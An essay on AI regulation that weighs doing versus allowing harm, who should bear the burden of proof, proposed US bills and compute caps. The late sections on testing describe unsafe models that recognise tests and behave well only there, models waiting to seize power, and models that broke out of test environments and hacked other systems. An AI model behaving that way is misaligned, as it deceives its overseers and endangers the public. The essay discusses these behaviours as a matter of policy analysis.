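Some philosophers count every removal of a protection as doing harm, and others count almost none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland think we should sacrifice more to avoid removing a protection than to avoid merely allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing harm.

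If the harm of blocking a cure gets its own weight, *v*, the threshold for permitting a system becomes

*p > wL / (wL + vB)*

With equal stakes and a *w* of 10, the threshold falls from 91 percent when *v* is 1 to 77 percent when *v* is 3. If blocking a cure is as bad as killing, *v* is also 10, the weights cancel, and the threshold is 50 percent again.

### Companies, governments and humanity

The extra weight given to causing harm applies most clearly to a company, which chooses to create the danger and can stop without preventing anyone else from working on cures. Mowshowitz is not a deontologist (someone who thinks some acts are wrong even when they have the best consequences), but he titled one part of his reply to Scott Alexander "Building a Thing That Might Kill Everyone is Deontologically Evil".

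Killing someone doesn't become letting them die just because a rival would have killed them anyway. Frances Howard-Snyder's example is a Gestapo officer who tortures someone to death, knowing that a colleague would have done it if he had stayed at home. He still kills the victim, and is no less guilty because of his colleague. But if a careful company's system would cut everyone's risk from 20 percent to 10, the people at risk have a reason to want it built, whereas the officer's victim had no reason to want him to act. A company that refused to build it, to avoid causing a catastrophe itself, would leave them in greater danger. This justification depends on the rival being almost certain to go ahead.

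Companies may also have a special duty to deal with dangers from the AI they have already released. Jason Hanna imagines someone who has poisoned a teapot and can either warn the one person about to drink from it or save five strangers from drowning. Hanna thinks the poisoner must warn the tea drinker. But the poisoner may not run over an unconscious person on the way to give a warning, even if five people are about to drink. By the same reasoning, a company whose models help criminals attack hospitals should put defending those hospitals ahead of other good works, but it could not justify endangering everyone with a stronger model by saying it needed that model to deal with the harm from the previous one.

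Sunstein and his fellow legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argued in a 2005 article on the death penalty that governments are in a different position. A government can't excuse preventable deaths by saying it merely allowed them, they said, because it is always choosing one set of policies over another and is responsible for the foreseeable results. On this view, a regulator deciding whether to permit powerful AI should count deaths from a failed launch and deaths from a ban equally, so *w* and *v* are both 1.

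That is a strong argument against a regulator who thinks that refusing permission is always the innocent choice. As the philosopher Jonathan Bennett put it, "I could have prevented it, but I did not" is very different from having had nothing to do with it. But governments also exist partly to stop people from killing each other. If citizens have a stronger right not to be killed than to be cured, as Quinn thought, a regulator may reasonably give more weight to protecting that right, even though it is the company that would violate it. So I think a regulator should give some extra weight to deaths that AI causes, but less than a company should.

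If humanity could decide as one, the extra weight on killing would disappear, because humanity would be much like Bostrom's patient, risking its own life for its own benefit. But a world vote would still bind the people who lost it and children too young to vote. Future people couldn't vote either, though extinction would prevent them from existing rather than kill them, so the extra weight applies only to the deaths of people already alive. It can greatly raise the threshold on a person-affecting view, but it changes little on an impersonal view, where most of the loss from extinction is in the future.

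## Who should have to prove their case?

A regulator that has decided how bad each mistake would be still needs a rule for cases where the evidence about a system is inconclusive. Courts decide such cases using a *standard of proof*, which is how strong the evidence has to be, and a *burden of proof*, which falls on the side that loses if the evidence isn't that strong. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has the burden and the standard is high, so jurors who are only 80 percent sure of someone's guilt should acquit. In most civil lawsuits, the person suing has the burden, but the claim only has to be more likely true than not, so 80 percent is enough.

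Lawmakers can place the burden of proof differently even for similar products. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug has to show the FDA that the drug is safe and effective. A company selling a herbal supplement usually needs no approval, and the FDA has to show that the supplement is unsafe before taking it off the market.

### When the burden decides the outcome

Suppose a regulator requires 90 percent confidence from whichever side has the burden of proof. If the developer has the burden, the system goes ahead only if it is at least 90 percent likely to be safe. If the government has the burden, the system goes ahead unless it is at least 90 percent likely to be unsafe. The panel that was 80 percent confident would have to stop the system under the first rule and allow it under the second.

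Under the threshold formula, requiring 90 percent confidence from the developer makes sense if wrongly proceeding is nine times as bad as wrongly holding back, while requiring it from the government makes sense if wrongly holding back is nine times as bad as wrongly proceeding. A legislator who shifts the burden from one to the other without changing the standard therefore in effect changes the ratio of the stakes by a factor of 81.

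| Standard of proof | Developer has the burden: build if at least this likely to be safe | Government has the burden: build if more than this likely to be safe | Change in the implied ratio of the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | None |
| 75% | 75% | 25% | 9 times |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 81 times |
| 99% | 99% | 1% | 9,801 times |

If the stakes are equal, as the objectors argue, the standard of proof falls to 50 percent and the burden of proof matters only in a tie. That holds for a final decision by people who already have an estimate. Before anyone has tested a system, the burden also determines who has to test it and whether anyone may use it in the meantime, and knowing that the stakes are equal doesn't settle either question.

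### Grounds for placing the burden

A developer knows the most about how its system was built and what went wrong in internal tests. If the government has the burden of proof, a developer that runs fewer tests leaves less evidence for the government to use, whereas a developer that has the burden itself weakens its own case by skipping tests. Independent monitors inside the companies would narrow the gap in knowledge. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the law should require them. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with such monitors voluntarily.

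The developer also holds much of the evidence that the objectors need. It can show which medicines its systems have helped to design and how much they sped up the work. So it is reasonable to ask a developer to document both the danger of its systems and the harm from delaying them.

Running the tests takes staff and computing power, which developers have and government agencies often lack. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a proposed framework on these grounds. The framework would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing office, to evaluate each model before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead without the results if CAISI missed a deadline. A small agency would miss many deadlines, and the public would bear the risk created by understaffing. However, governments know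 things about biological weapons that they won't share, so a developer can't run every relevant test alone.

A developer that profits from its system will tend to overrate it, like Clifford's shipowner. This is a further reason to ask the developer for proof and to have someone else judge that proof. But officials can be biased toward caution, because people blame a regulator for a disaster it allowed and rarely trace a death to a medicine it delayed.

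The last consideration is which mistake is easier to correct. A regulator can reverse a refusal when better evidence arrives. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that people have downloaded or that has escaped its control. KatjaGrace adds that badly designed regulation would most often cause unintended slowing, which she considers a small harm. Someone who expects a halt to scare off investors permanently, as wolajacy does, will think refusals much harder to correct.

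Most of these considerations favor putting the burden of proof on the developer when the alternative is a temporary refusal. They give much less support to a permanent ban. Such a ban would be hard to undo, so its advocates should have to justify making it permanent.

### Proving that a system is safe

A developer who bears the burden of proof might present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, the developer might claim that a model will not help amateurs make a biological weapon when they use it through the company's website. It would then support this with narrower claims that critics can challenge separately. These might be that the model lacks some crucial knowledge, that filters block dangerous requests, and that staff would notice anyone getting around the filters.

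The strength of a case depends on how its claims fit together. If a case needs four claims to be true, and each is independently 95 percent likely, the case is only 81 percent likely to hold. But if any one of three safeguards would be enough, and each works 80 percent of the time, all three fail less than 1 percent of the time. This assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which might not be true if a model clever enough to defeat one could also defeat the others.

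The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on December 3, 2026 (release carried by Targeted News Service), would put the burden of proof on the developer at the point of release. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe it as a licensing regime under which developers of advanced models would need approval before releasing them. Independent verification organizations would examine the models. Hashim et al. say this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach.

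Approval at release doesn't cover an unreleased model that a company uses to build its next one. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a House Republican, would have government evaluators test models before internal use as well. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, says companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

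The SAFE AI Act would divide the burden of proof. Developers would have to meet safety standards set by the government, but the government would have to identify a serious and immediate danger before issuing an emergency order to stop a model. That division is sensible because an emergency order interrupts a service that people already use.

### Proving that a system is dangerous

Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that would put the burden of proof on the government. *Politico* published the draft on October 16, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack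 or the model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

The department could not block the model based on that report alone. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

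Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the court would have no matching instruction to consider the harm from *not* blocking. The court would consider some of that harm, because the department has to show a risk to more than 50 people. But once a judge found such a risk, they could weigh the harm from blocking without asking whether the danger was to 51 people or eight billion. The draft would therefore guarantee full consideration only of the harm from blocking, while the objectors want both harms counted.

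Fifty deaths is a very low threshold in a dispute about extinction, so the word "imminent" limits the government far more. Suppose experts thought a model had a 10 percent chance of helping to build a successor that killed everyone within three years. That is 820 million expected deaths, yet a court might well decide that the danger was not imminent.

Making officials go to court still has some merit, because officials who can refuse a license as they please can also use that power to punish companies they dislike. Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's experience of being targeted by "a capricious executive branch". He considers it much weaker than an earlier House bill, the FRONTIER Act, partly because evaluators could certify themselves. Companies could also pay their evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete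 by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A ban on paying for good results would not stop a company from hiring a more lenient auditor the next time.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic has promised to revise its draft bill after safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that Cimino had missed the bill's central problem.

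| Proposal | What happens if the evidence is inconclusive | Status on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The developer gets no approval and cannot release the model | Introduced in the Senate the day before |
| SAFE AI Act | The developer must still meet the government's safety standards | House discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | The release goes ahead unless the government blocks it as dangerous | Revised House bill, with no binding federal safety standards |
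| Anthropic's draft | The release goes ahead unless a court finds an imminent risk | Not introduced; Anthropic is revising it |

By the end of November, Amodei was asking for more than the October draft had. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei wants the government to be able to block releases, internal training and internal use if they pose "an unacceptable risk to the public". A well-defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary decisions. He does not require the risk to be imminent.

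Amodei's rule for his own company still puts the burden of proof on those who see danger. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and says that if Anthropic "ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A company that continues until someone changes its mind needs to say what evidence would change it.

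### Limits that need no verdict on any model

Some people want to slow AI development without waiting for agreement about a particular model. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. A cap would then limit the share used to make AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 64 percent to 19, while the share for serving customers rises from 19 percent to 51 and the share for safety and other research rises from 4 percent to 11.

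They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a rapid spiral of AI improving AI, by about a year. They think a year's delay is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

The proposed waiting period before a new model may help build the next one is similar because it would apply however well the model did in safety tests. Someone would have to judge whether the model was significantly more capable than earlier ones, but capability is much easier to measure than safety. Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could require limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the resources used to develop them, which could include computing power.

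A cap answers part of the objectors' complaint, because customers would get more than two and a half times as much computing power from existing systems while they waited for better ones. However, in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers taking computing power away from customers and using it for safety research. In his model, doing this early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent in a lower-risk scenario. These results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule he tested that also cuts capabilities research.

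If customers would gain a great deal from the most advanced system, they would lose less by giving up some of today's services than by waiting longer for it. So people who expect enormous benefits from powerful AI have a reason to support cutting some of today's services to do more safety research, even if they oppose delay.

These limits still need a justification, because a cap slows down safe systems as well as dangerous ones. On the earlier illustrative figures, a year's delay in medicine would lead to between 3 and 19 million deaths. Since one percentage point of extinction risk equals about 82 million expected deaths, the cap would have to lower that risk by between 0.04 and 0.23 points to be worthwhile for people alive today. If the risk is 10 percent and a year of research removes a tenth of it, the gain is one point, several times what is needed. If the risk is only 2 percent, the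 gain is 0.2 points, slightly less than the 0.23 needed on the higher figure for deaths.

### Safety cases or caps?

The AI Futures Project, which published Larsen and Dean's proposal, grants in *How to pace the US frontier* that judging each system by its risk would be ideal if done well. Suppose a company finds a safer way to build AI that needs ten times as much computing power. Under a cap, using it would greatly slow the company down and bring it no reward. If the government judged risk instead, the safer method could get the company permission to continue. Everyone would also have more time with capable, well-understood systems, which could help with safety research.

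The project objects that risk assessment is subjective, so a malicious or incompetent government could easily misuse it. Honest experts can disagree widely about a model's chance of causing a catastrophe, and an official who wants a particular answer can pick the expert who gives it. Checking compliance with a cap on computing power is simpler, because an auditor has to find out how the computing power was used.

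That job also requires judgment, because a company might label capabilities work as safety research, and some research is both. Lifland also prefers caps to blocking models whose safety hasn't kept up with their capabilities, but he accepts that some contested decisions are unavoidable. He still wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

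The two approaches can work together. A cap could slow everyone down now while researchers improve the tests that a good safety case would need.

### Can today's tests prove either case?

Suppose a developer has to raise the panel's confidence that a system is safe from 80 percent to 99 percent. By Bayes' rule, the developer needs evidence about 25 times as likely to come from a safe system as from an unsafe one. Even if every safe system passed the developer's tests, passing would be strong enough evidence only if no more than about 4 percent of unsafe systems passed too.

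An unsafe model that could recognize tests would make this very hard. Suppose it recognized 96 percent of them and behaved well only in those. A single pass would raise the panel's confidence that the model is safe from 80 percent to only 80.6. Reaching 99 percent would take 79 straight passes, and only if the tests were independent. Another unsafe model might behave well in every test and wait for a real chance to seize power. Testers could not safely give it that chance, so passes would provide almost no evidence against this kind of danger.

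Proving danger to the same standard would be harder still. To move the panel from 80 percent confidence in safety to 99 percent confidence in danger, the government would need evidence about 400 times as likely to come from an unsafe system as from a safe one. Tests can catch bad behavior, but such behavior is rarely strong enough evidence. A model that broke out of its test environment would clearly have a fault, but many models that would never cause a catastrophe might do the same.

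At a 99 percent standard, then, whichever side has the burden of proof will nearly always lose, so deciding who has it amounts to deciding whether to build. Under a lower standard, test results affect the decision more. To raise the panel's confidence from 80 to 90 percent, a developer needs evidence only 2.25 times as likely to come from a safe system as from an unsafe one.

### Waiting for proof of danger

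People who want the developer to bear the burden of proof argue that proof of danger may come too late. As a mild example, the FDA proposed limits on the stimulant ephedra in 1997 but didn't ban it from supplements until 2004. With AI, a catastrophe would itself be the clearest proof that the risk was real.

Laws also take time to take effect. The draft SAFE AI Act allows 18 months for most of its measures, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not start until July 2028. According to Hashim, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI that fully automates its own improvement might arrive in 2027. A legislature that waited for proof before passing such a law would then have to wait another 18 months for most of the measures to start.

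Agreeing that proof may come too late doesn't commit anyone to a particular rule. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, agreed that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have prohibited releasing models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

The objectors reply that people can imagine almost any technology causing a disaster, and that no developer can prove that nothing will go wrong. If fear alone were enough to put the burden of proof on developers, anyone could block any technology. Sunstein makes this complaint about the strong precautionary principle, and it is a good reason not to require everyone who writes software to prove that it is safe.

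One solution is to require some evidence of danger before the developer has to answer it. A bill can do this by defining which models it covers. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, summarized by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and had extra tiers for developers that spent the most. Training compute is a crude sign of danger, but this threshold would leave out AlphaFold and nearly all other medical AI. The regulator should also say beforehand which test results would be good enough, so that a developer who meets the standard doesn't have to answer a new fear each time.

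Critics already have some evidence for their fears about the strongest models. Jacobs points out that companies' own models have broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. These incidents are enough to justify asking a developer for evidence that its next model won't cause a catastrophe, even though they don't prove that it will.
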